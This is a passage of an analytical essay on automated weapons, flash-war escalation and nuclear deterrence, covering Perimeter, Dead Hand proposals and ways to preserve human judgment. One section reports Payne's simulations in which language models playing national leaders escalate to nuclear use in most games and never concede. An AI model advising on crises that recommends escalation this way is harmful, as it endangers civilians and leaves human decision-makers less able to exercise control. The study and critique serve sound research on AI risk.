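The little evidence there is about the value of g between states concerns decisions made by people. The Forge, an Australian military education site, describes a clash on 10 February 2018 that escalated in several steps. Israel shot down an Iranian drone launched from Syria and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus, and the exchange stopped after Russia intervened. People seem to have decided on each retaliatory strike.

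The Forge attributes the clash partly to the drone having no crew, which made Iran willing to risk sending it. But it also cites wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which officers retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Drones could therefore make the first incident more likely but each response weaker. If a program chose the response, it might not be weaker, since the program would treat an uncrewed aircraft as less valuable only if its designers had programmed it to.

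In another of The Forge's cases, Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone in 2019. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. The Forge treats this as escalation, but the slow response also gave Trump time to change his mind.

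### Provoking a machine to learn its rules

A rival may deliberately start an exchange to learn how the defences react, which strategists call probing. Suppose a defence fires automatically at any drone that comes within a fixed distance, somewhere between 0 and 64 kilometres. The rival could find that distance to within a kilometre in six flights by halving the remaining range each time. A human crew would be harder to measure because its members are sometimes tired, lenient or nervous. A program probing a computer network might make six attempts in less than a second.

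Armed forces probed each other long before they had such software. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew near Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, partly to make radar crews switch on their equipment so that the aircraft could record the signals. In 1966 the United States sent a drone over North Vietnam to draw missile fire. Before a missile destroyed it, the drone transmitted the missile's guidance and fuse signals to another aircraft. These signals helped American engineers build countermeasures.

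A probe must look like an attack to draw the real response, so the defender has trouble telling the two apart. A probe can also turn into an attack. In June 1982 Israel flew decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage the decoys, and Israeli forces used those signals to find and attack the batteries. If the crews had held their fire, they would have given away less but been unprepared if the drones had been bombers.

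Even a harmless probe may change how the defender reacts next time. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island north of Japan, and Moscow reprimanded air-defence officers for failing to respond. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in the same part of the Pacific. Some historians think the reprimands made the officers more willing to fire, though the evidence for a direct link is thin. Designers might similarly react to an embarrassing probe by lowering the threshold at which their software fires. Every unit with the new version would then become more aggressive on the same day.

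A defender could make its system less predictable by varying its responses at random. Each probe would then reveal less, but the defender's own commanders would also know less about what their system will do, which is the problem Leys describes. They could limit the variation to harmless choices, such as which radar to switch on, and keep the rule for opening fire fixed, though a patient rival could still work out that rule.

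### A wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports a wargame in which players used AI and autonomous forces in a conventional conflict. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong describes the setting, in which China is the dominant regional power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are also involved. The researchers found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

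To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. In the model's terms, a player who switches to automatic fire both sends a message and shortens the time between exchanges. The rival might notice only the faster fire, because it can't see the setting unless the player announces it, and the announcement may be a bluff.

The game is weak evidence of how often this would happen. It used no real autonomous forces, so the speed and behaviour of the machines came from assumptions made by the players and organisers. If organisers assume that machines will respond instantly and aggressively, escalation in the game partly reflects that assumption. A single game also lacks a comparison group that played the same crisis with slower forces. RAND calls the work exploratory and asks for more games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran its 2023 crisis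 games as a randomised trial, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. That design is better for separating the effect of AI from the effect of a particular set of players.

RAND's game can still show planners a possible sequence of events they may have missed. It can support the claim that players who want to look determined may unintentionally create a fast loop, but it cannot give a value for g.

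### Four days in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test, because both sides have nuclear weapons and used drones, missiles and modern air defences. The table lists the main steps in Indian time. The two governments dispute several of them, including who struck first on the last night.

| Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|
| 22 April: gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir | |
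| 7 May, soon after 1 am: India strikes nine sites, and a large air battle follows | About two weeks |
| Night of 7–8 May: drones and missiles target Indian military sites, according to India | Less than a day |
| 8 May: India attacks air-defence radars, including one at Lahore | Hours |
| Night of 8–9 May: Pakistan sends 300 to 400 drones, according to India | Less than a day |
| Early on 10 May: India fires missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacks Indian bases | About a day, then hours |
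| 10 May, 5 pm: a ceasefire begins | Around half a day |

About 88 hours passed between India's first strikes and the ceasefire. Between steps, both governments had time to meet, choose targets, make public statements and talk to foreign diplomats. Machines affected the pace within each step more than the time between steps. India's government said Akashteer, a network that automatically combines radar data and passes targets to air-defence units, helped defeat the drones. Shooting down drones faster did not force either government to bomb air bases sooner, and there is no public evidence that software ordered any of the larger steps.

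The fighting still escalated, from strikes on buildings that India said militants used to strikes on radars and then on major air bases. In the model's terms, g was above 1 for several exchanges. The exchanges came slowly enough to give leaders time to stop the fighting, but this did not guarantee that they would. India and the United States still disagree about how much American diplomacy helped end it.

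The ending also suggests that one minute is far too short an estimate of how long people need. According to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 pm on 10 May, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. That was 85 minutes after the call, even though the two officers already had a hotline, and each side accused the other of violations that night. One person may be able to switch off a weapon in a minute, but to end a clash, two governments have to agree and their orders have to reach the forces.

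The flash-war argument is therefore relevant to weapons much slower than trading algorithms. If two missile forces exchanged fire every ten minutes and needed 85 minutes to arrange a halt, eight exchanges would take place before the halt. With g at 1.2, the last would be about four times as intense as the fighting at the start. Leaders could follow each exchange as it happened and still fail to stop the next one.

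### How well the argument fits different weapons

The main objection to the idea of a nuclear flash war is that its pace would depend more on the weapons than on decisions. In the American sequence described earlier, an instant decision by the President would save about seven minutes. The rest of the procedure would take as long as before, and the intercontinental missiles would still need about half an hour to reach Russia.

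Two automated nuclear forces could respond to each other's launches before any warheads land, because satellites can detect a launch within about a minute. But a rapid series of exchanges requires many small steps, and a state that fears losing its silo missiles may launch most of them at once, leaving little room for further escalation. The danger in an intercontinental exchange therefore lies mainly in the first decision to launch, and one false warning could be enough to cause that decision.

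The list below ranks other weapons by speed. The times are rough and assume that both sides have automated their responses, which is mostly not true today.

| Domain | Time between exchanges | What limits growth | Fit with the flash-war argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Milliseconds to seconds | Transmitter power; the effects usually end when jamming stops | Good on speed, weaker on damage |
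| Cyber operations | Less than a second to months | Attackers need access to a network, often prepared in advance | Good where access already exists |
| Drones at close range | Seconds to minutes | Batteries, range and numbers | Fairly good, if both sides use autonomous swarms |
| Short-range missiles | Minutes | Flight time, launchers and stocks | Partial; leaders may see each exchange but be unable to arrange a halt |
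| Intercontinental missiles | Minutes to half an hour | Flight time, launch procedures and a very large first step | Poor |

Electronic warfare is the closest military parallel to automated stock trading. A radar can change frequency when it meets jamming, and the jammer can follow it, many times a second and without human input. This loop usually harms nobody directly, but it becomes dangerous when its result, such as a jammed radar, leads a crew or a program to fire.

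Cyber operations are often slow because finding a weakness in a well-guarded network may take months, even though a program can then send an attack across the world in a fraction of a second. Once attackers have used a weakness, the defender may repair it, so the next attack needs another one. Automatic retaliation would be most dangerous if a state had already prepared access to many enemy networks, because the state could use all of it quickly. Automatic retaliation might also hit the wrong country, because attackers commonly route their operations through other people's computers.

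The argument will probably become more relevant to drones first. Scharre says that most drones in Ukraine are still remotely controlled and do not cooperate with one another. Even thousands of drones would not create the loop he fears if humans guided each one. Replacing the pilots on only one side would not create it either, because the exchange would still wait for people on the other.

### From a fast clash to a nuclear warning

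A flash war could still draw in nuclear forces even if no nuclear missiles were part of the automated loop, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment such as the American early-warning satellites. If automated cyber defences on two sides attacked each other's networks for thirty seconds, one of them could disable a ground station that receives satellite data. Officers watching for a nuclear attack would then see a sensor disappear in the middle of a war. Under the crisis practice that Blair described, NORAD was prepared to treat such a loss as a sign of attack.

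Automated attacks on computer networks could raise the risk of nuclear war without speeding up nuclear weapons, because they only have to change what the nuclear staff see. The staff would still have minutes to decide, but they would have less evidence and more reason to expect an attack. For this to happen, someone must have authorised software to attack networks that the warning system uses, the damage must reach that system, and the staff must misread it. Even then, officers with a working radar of a different kind could find that no missiles were coming.

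The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how close a conventional strike can come to nuclear forces even without a machine-speed clash. An Indian missile hit Nur Khan air base, near Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said in a television interview that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the approaching BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician and may have exaggerated, but a radar track would not have shown what kind of warhead the missile carried, and Pakistan found out only when it landed.

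## Deterrence when part of the response is automatic

A radar track could not show what India meant by firing at Nur Khan air base. The fifth premise of the case against automation is that deterrence depends on a chance to pause and interpret such signals. Much of the support for this premise comes from Thomas Schelling, who also gave the best argument against it, that a government can sometimes deter a rival better by giving up its chance to reconsider.

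### Why a threat needs a promise

A country's threat to defend its own territory is easy to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling examines threats that are harder to believe, such as an American promise to fight a nuclear war for an ally. Carrying out such a threat would hurt the United States terribly, so a rival may expect Washington to find a reason not to.

One solution is for the government to give up the choice of whether to respond. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy must decide whether to attack an opponent that has to fight. An automatic response works in the same way, because the rival gains nothing by doubting the government's nerve. Schelling wrote that it would not even be crazy to arrange matters so that the United States had to carry out its threat, provided that the Soviet leaders understood exactly what triggered the response and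 were in control of themselves. If a machine carries out the response, it must also recognise the trigger correctly.

A threat must also include an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does.

A small calculation combines the threat and the assurance. Let B be what the rival would gain from the forbidden act and H the harm that retaliation would do to it. Let q be the chance of retaliation if it acts, and r the chance that it suffers the same harm even if it holds back. Acting is worth B − q × H on average, and holding back is worth −r × H. The rival does better by holding back when

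(q − r) × H > B

A more credible threat raises q, and a convincing assurance keeps r low.

### A machine in the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling pointed out that the threat contradicted Kennedy's policy of keeping the response proportionate to the provocation. Moscow had some reason to doubt it, though Schelling thought Kennedy might have meant it.

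Suppose the Americans had connected their radars to a machine that would carry out the declaration automatically, and convinced Moscow that nobody could stop it. The table uses invented figures, with H at 100 and B at 30.

| Who responds, and when | q | r | (q − r) × H | Does the rival do better by holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a quiet month | 0.60 | 0.01 | 59 | Yes |
| People, at the height of a crisis | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50 | Yes |
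| Machine, in a quiet month | 0.95 | 0.01 | 94 | Yes |
| Machine, at the height of a crisis | 0.95 | 0.70 | 25 | No |

In a quiet month the machine makes deterrence much stronger. In the crisis, Soviet leaders would have had to worry that an officer in Cuba might fire without permission, or that an American radar might report a missile that did not exist. They could not have ruled out either by showing restraint in Moscow. The last row uses the deliberately extreme assumption that these fears raised r to 0.70. The machine weakens deterrence only if it raises r by more than it raises q, and a modest fear of mistakes would not raise r that much.

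Even a low r can be too high, because r is also the chance that a rival that obeys suffers the retaliation anyway. With the machine's q at 0.95, an r of 0.05 would leave deterrence comfortably intact by the formula, but one in twenty crises in which the rival obeyed would still end in a war that neither government chose.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes such a false warning. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. A machine that carried out Kennedy's declaration based on one radar report would have retaliated.

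### Brittle deterrence and weak deterrence

Brittle deterrence, like that of the machine in the table, holds in the conditions its designers expected but can fail suddenly when inputs are unusual or forged, or arrive faster than people can check them. Deterrence is weak when the rival doubts the threat even in ordinary conditions. For example, if people would respond with a probability of only 0.35, and r were 0.01, the result would be 34, barely above the 30 that the rival stands to gain.

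A government has a fair chance of noticing weak deterrence, because its rival tests the boundary, ignores warnings or takes small pieces of territory. The government can then move forces or make its commitments clearer. Brittle deterrence may produce no such evidence. Twenty quiet years with an automatic system would show that the threat was believable under those conditions, but would be little guide to what would happen if somebody forged a signal or a sensor failed during a war.

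A government that worries about its credibility has a reason to reduce the number of people who could call off the response. This is the usual way to strengthen weak deterrence, but it can also make a response to a false warning more likely, because those people are the ones who might notice the error.

### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system often called the "Dead Hand". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a precedent for automating launch decisions. Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from a few former Soviet officers and designers who spoke after the Cold War. They may have known only part of the story or wanted to present their work favourably, so the general outline is more reliable than the details.

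Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on the system, gave one of the fullest accounts. The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. A senior leader switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and the General Staff was silent, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
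5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

In this account, machines carried out the second and third steps and transferred authority, while people switched the system on and fired the rockets. Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without the duty officers, but the leadership rejected it. It is less clear how much judgment those officers could have used. They would have been in a bunker with signs of nuclear explosions, no superior to call and perhaps no independent evidence. Their position would have been much like that of the air-defence officer who may refuse to fire but has no basis for refusing.

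Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. In the formula for a launch on warning, this reduces L, so the leader should require more certainty before launching. The logic is sound if the leader trusts the system. There is no public evidence that a Soviet leader ever waited because of it.

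Perimeter could do little to make Soviet threats credible, because Moscow kept it secret and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. If Yarynich was right, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. Nikita Khrushchev, by contrast, was trying to frighten the Americans in 1959 when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that in a war over Berlin "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not yet have had missiles able to reach Washington.

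The requirement for explosions protected Perimeter from the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced, because reflected sunlight does not shake the ground. It gave less protection against an accidental or terrorist explosion that also cut communications. Even then, the system could have responded only if somebody had already switched it on.

### The American proposal and the replies

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed a comparable system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that the American command system dated from a time when missiles would come from deep inside Soviet territory and leave time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and AI weapons were removing that time, they wrote, so the President might be unable to make a considered decision and transmit it. They suggested an AI system, with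 responses decided in advance, that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces. Five years later they made the case again in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing the growth of China's and North Korea's arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats, and described the system as a partial remedy.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the original proposal as giving AI control of the launch button and noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, Perimeter. But Perimeter was more cautious in one respect, because it was designed to act only after nuclear explosions. A system designed to keep up with faster missiles may have to act on a warning, which would expose it to false alarms like those that officers stopped in 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would also make an early launch easier, whereas Perimeter gave a leader a reason to wait.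 A month after the proposal, Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, said that he strongly favoured military AI but would pause at nuclear command and control.

Another reply is that time is short but the remedy is questionable, because American submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Supporters of the proposal can answer that surviving submarines are of little use if the President is dead and nobody can give the order. That is a real problem, but a system that acted only after explosions and a loss of command would address it without needing to be fast. The 2024 article discusses what would happen in the minutes after "a launch detection or nuclear detonation", but those two events would require different systems.

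Rendall and colleagues, like Horowitz, suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states, and they doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise of human control. Automated launch would add more to a weaker state's credibility than to America's, but the weaker state would probably have fewer independent sensors to catch a mistake.

### Signals that software can follow

Whether a machine can detect a rival's restraint depends partly on what its owner is demanding. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tells a rival not to do something, from compellence, which tells it to do something. A deterrent threat often has a clear boundary. Software could easily register that an aircraft had turned back before crossing a line. Each time this happened and nobody fired, the rival would have more reason to trust the assurance that it would not be attacked if it complied.

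Compellence raises questions that would be harder to answer with software. If one side demands a withdrawal, it has to say how far and by when, and the other side will want to know whether another demand will follow. When Kennedy sent the fleet to stop ships from reaching Cuba, the Soviet government had about 48 hours to tell its steamers what to do. A ship that slowed down might have been obeying, waiting for orders or having engine trouble. A fixed rule could stop a weapon from firing at the ship, but Kennedy could not have used it to determine why the ship had slowed.

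A government could program an automatic system to stop firing under certain conditions and announce those conditions to reassure a rival. The announcement would help only if the rival believed it, since the rival can't see the software settings. It would also reveal some of the rules that a rival probing the system wants to learn. It might still be worthwhile for simple boundaries at sea or in the air, where the harm from a misunderstanding could outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

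Large language models can at least handle an ambiguous diplomatic message. Several researchers have tested how they respond to one in a crisis.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

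On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

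| Share of its games in which each model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Press accounts disagree about what happened in 95 per cent of the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to strikes. The paper supports both, since both sides signalled nuclear intentions in 20 of the 21 games and at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21. The university's statement that nuclear use was "less common" than threats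 is also correct for individual models, as the table shows.

The 95 per cent figure for strikes is probably a little too high. Payne counts every option from limited nuclear use upwards as use, but two of the higher options, a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, are threats rather than strikes. In one game Claude chose the threat to cities partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three cases in which a side seems to have made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody used one later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, included a strike. The true share therefore lies between 81 and 95 per cent.

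The totals also include accidents. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear attacks to the accident rule, which raised lesser choices to the maximum. Gemini's single full-scale attack was deliberate.

### What the deadline changed

GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Its average action on Payne's scale was 78 in the open-ended games and 200 in those with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. In one game, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" before launching a nuclear strike on the last turn.

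The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180, so the finding is mainly about one model. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to different scenarios and that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Two of the scenarios with deadlines concerned an imminent nuclear attack and the destruction of the regime, which might have made a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

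The deadline also differed from the shortage of minutes a President would face, because it did not require any model to reason faster. Each model had information that its losses would become permanent after a certain turn, which resembles a President's fear of losing the silo missiles. The result is therefore evidence about the expected harm from waiting, not about hurried reasoning.

### Restraint in the simulations

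No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. After a nuclear-level action, the rival reduced its own level on the next turn in only a quarter of cases.

The accidents tested reassurance more directly. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts suggested that the affected model consider telling its rival. No model explicitly gave the kind of explanation Schelling had wanted from governments, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

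Reassurance had little chance to work in the game, though. According to Payne's detailed description, each side saw the other's declaration only after both had moved, so a model could not promise to stop and wait for an answer before choosing its action. Conceding also lost territory, because the side that chose the higher step gained ground in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game.

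### How far the results can be trusted

That scoring raises the most serious objection. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not lower the score, and a side could win by escalating further than its rival. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A human player who took these rules seriously might also have used nuclear weapons.

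Payne replies that the same prompts led to very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude began the first-strike scenario by pulling its forces back because the intelligence about an imminent attack was only of moderate confidence, although it escalated later and won. The models clearly had tendencies of their own, so the prompts did not dictate everything, but the rates of nuclear use could still be much lower under different scoring.

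Payne had no human players for comparison, and people escalate in wargames too, as they did in RAND's game with autonomous forces. The best comparison he cites is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* describes another early test in which all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons. Those studies used older models, and newer versions have since replaced Payne's three. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would behave, but how a deadline affects its advice is still worth testing.

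No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists. His games are only indirect evidence about that advisory role, because the models played leaders trying to win rather than advisers. The games cannot measure how often a model advising the military would recommend a strike, or whether a President would listen.

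They do give a reason to test the same model with and without a deadline before relying on its advice. A staff officer might find GPT-5.2's recommendations cautious in an exercise with no deadline and expect the same caution in a crisis. But in the crisis she would tell it that the silo missiles would be lost in seven minutes, and that could change its recommendation even if the evidence for an attack had not changed. The President and his human advisers would face the same deadline. If they and the program all favoured launching, their agreement might look like independent confirmation when the deadline had influenced them all.

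## Measures to keep time for human judgment

A warning centre can keep software from influencing an officer's initial assessment, though it cannot remove the deadline that a President's advisers and their software both face. The officer could read the sensor data and record her assessment before the software's recommendation appeared on her screen. If she then changed her mind, she would have to give a reason.

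### Checks inside the warning centre

Having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's advice is a remedy for automation bias, and the West Point experiment gives it some support. The cadets had to classify each aircraft before they saw any advice, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students, who received the computer's instruction straight away. But the tasks were so different that judging first may explain little of the gap. People who have already committed to an answer may also stick to it when the machine is right.

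If an officer's own reading of the data takes an extra minute, the President loses one of his seven minutes. In South Asia, the same minute would use almost a third of the 190 seconds left after detection. Two officers could avoid the delay by working at the same time, one with the raw data and the other with the software. They would be better placed to correct each other than Skitka's two-person crews, who shared a display. A ship's crew with ten seconds to fire would not have time for either method.

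Software could also show how uncertain its assessment is. A single score would not be enough, since the Thule radar falsely reported an attack in 1960 with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. A better display might list the sensors that detected nothing, count earlier false alarms of the same kind, and allow the answer "unable to assess". On a quiet day, the count of false alarms would show officers how rarely an alarm is true. In a crisis, it could lead them to dismiss a real attack, because false alarms in peacetime are a poor guide to an alarm when an attack is plausible.

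Officers can make these comparisons only if the sensor readings reach them separately, as dual phenomenology requires. An attack that begins by destroying a sensor is a difficult case, because neither way of treating the loss is safe for a leader who has to decide within minutes. If a warning counts only when both the satellites and the radars confirm it, an enemy can suppress it by disabling the radars. But if the loss of a sensor counts as confirmation, as NORAD was once prepared to allow in a crisis, an ordinary breakdown can look like an attack.

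### Drills and fail-safe reviews

Officers who use very accurate software will seldom see it fail, so their commanders would have to simulate failures in drills. A crew might meet a serious false warning only once in three years, but if it drilled every month and half the drills contained a false warning, it would practise on eighteen in that time. Manzey and colleagues found that people check an aid less when they have never seen it fail, which suggests that such drills would help. The other drills should simulate real attacks, so that the crew doesn't learn to assume every alarm is false.

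Drills that use simulated data can also cause a false alarm, as NORAD's software test did in November 1979. Telling officers that a warning is a drill removes the pressure of a real one, but never telling them may lead them to dismiss a real attack as another exercise.

A fail-safe review examines the whole nuclear system. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams describes these reviews as independent, periodic and comprehensive, and meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold new reviews that cover AI.

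Such a review takes place before a crisis, when there is time for questions that nobody on duty has time to ask. Reviewers in 1979, for example, might have asked why NORAD tested its communication lines with messages that looked like missile counts. Williams warns that AI may undermine two assumptions that older reviews could make, that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. A review team would also need experts in both AI and nuclear operations, because the people who build the most capable models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

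Governments keep most findings of fail-safe reviews secret, so it is hard to judge how well the reviews work, and they do little to reassure a rival. If a supplier updates its model every few months, the reviewers' conclusions may apply to a version no longer in use.

### Giving up launch on warning

None of these checks gives a President more than a few minutes. Giving up launch on warning would remove the deadline. The President would wait until warheads had landed and then decide, over hours or days, what to do with the forces that remained. Forged signals, a faulty chip or a biased officer could still frighten him, but he would soon learn that the alarm was false because nothing had exploded.

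The policy would be easiest for a state with secure submarines, provided that its command system could also survive an attack. A state that adopted it would lose any silo missiles destroyed in an attack. It would also give up whatever deterrence comes from a rival's fear that the silos might be empty by the time its warheads arrived.

A government could announce or reverse this policy within hours, so a rival might not believe it. Removing warheads from missiles, a form of de-alerting, would be more convincing because it takes time to undo. India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998 and still calls for de-alerting, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

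Critics worry that in a crisis both sides would rush to put the warheads back on their missiles. If each side needs 24 hours and one starts six hours before the other, the first will have missiles ready to fire six hours sooner than its rival. Each government therefore has a reason to start early, and the other will see its preparations. This lead matters much less if both sides keep submarines at sea, because the side that finishes first still could not disarm its opponent.

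More survivable forces therefore make de-alerting safer, and they also give a leader less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But they are expensive, and a new submarine takes years to build. A state may find it quicker to add missiles, which a rival could interpret as preparation for a first strike. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, so each side is less sure how far the other will expand its arsenal.

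### Limits on automatic fire near borders

Conventional forces need a different remedy because the danger comes from two automatic systems reacting to each other. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states might declare some areas off-limits to autonomous weapons. A weaker version would allow the weapons near a border but require a person to approve each shot.

Defenders also have the least time at borders. A missile flying at one kilometre a second crosses a 50-kilometre zone in 50 seconds, while a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes almost 17 minutes. A rule that treated both alike would either expose the defenders to the missile or give up time to identify the drone.

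A more sensible rule would let software fire automatically at incoming missiles but require human approval before it fires at aircraft, drones or anything across the border. The software would have to tell missiles from aircraft, which Patriot's could not do in 2003, so the criteria for classifying a target as a missile would have to be narrow.

One side can adopt such a rule alone. That side would respond somewhat more slowly to drones, but its software would no longer begin the exchange.

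### A circuit breaker for battle

Limits near borders may prevent a fast clash, but they cannot stop one that has begun. Some analysts look to the automatic trading pause that interrupted the flash crash of 2010 as a model for stopping one. The exchange could stop everyone's trades because they all passed through its computers, but no one has that kind of control over two opposing armies.

A military circuit breaker could be triggered in three ways. Each army could program its own weapons to stop after a certain number of automatic shots. A commander could order them to stop. Or two governments could agree beforehand on a common trigger, such as a call on a hotline. There is no public record of rivals testing any of these, so the case for them rests on analogy and simple reasoning.

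An enemy would try to exploit the breaker's trigger. If weapons stopped after fifty automatic shots in a minute, the enemy could send fifty cheap drones and follow them with a real attack. The breaker is less vulnerable to this if it stops only attacks on the enemy's forces and leaves the interceptors working. Drones that have lost contact with their commanders are a harder problem, because the enemy can disarm them by jamming their radios if they are set to stop when contact is lost, but nobody can pause them if they are set to continue.

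Whether one side can pause alone can be worked out with a small extension of the earlier model. Let a be the size of one side's reply compared with the attack it has just suffered, and b the same ratio for its rival. After one reply from each, the intensity of the fighting has changed by

a × b

and the clash dies out if this is less than 1. When both sides reply with 1.2 times what they suffered, the fighting grows by 44 per cent each round. If one side cuts its replies to 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the fighting shrinks, even though the rival still returns more than it receives.

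| One side's reply (a) | Rival's reply (b) | Change per round (a × b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | Grows |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Takes 17 rounds to halve |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Falls by more than half in two rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Neither grows nor shrinks |

One side can end an exchange without the other's help, but it has to accept more damage than it inflicts. This assumes that the rival is only reacting. A rival carrying out a planned offensive will continue whatever the other side does, and will use any pause to advance. After thirty seconds of fighting, a commander may not know which kind of rival she faces.

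The length of the pause also matters. A five-second pause was enough for buyers to return to a market, but India and Pakistan needed 85 minutes to get from a telephone call to a ceasefire. A pause that long gives each side time to reload. Such a pause would be more useful if the governments had agreed beforehand what their forces may do during it.

### What the pledges cover

Governments have found it much easier to agree that people should decide on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader than what the two leaders affirmed. Their affirmation would still allow both countries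 to use AI to detect an attack, assess it and draft options for a response.

The pledges differ mainly in how much of that process they include.

| Text | What people must control | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022, and a joint statement with Britain and France that year | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Three nuclear-armed states |
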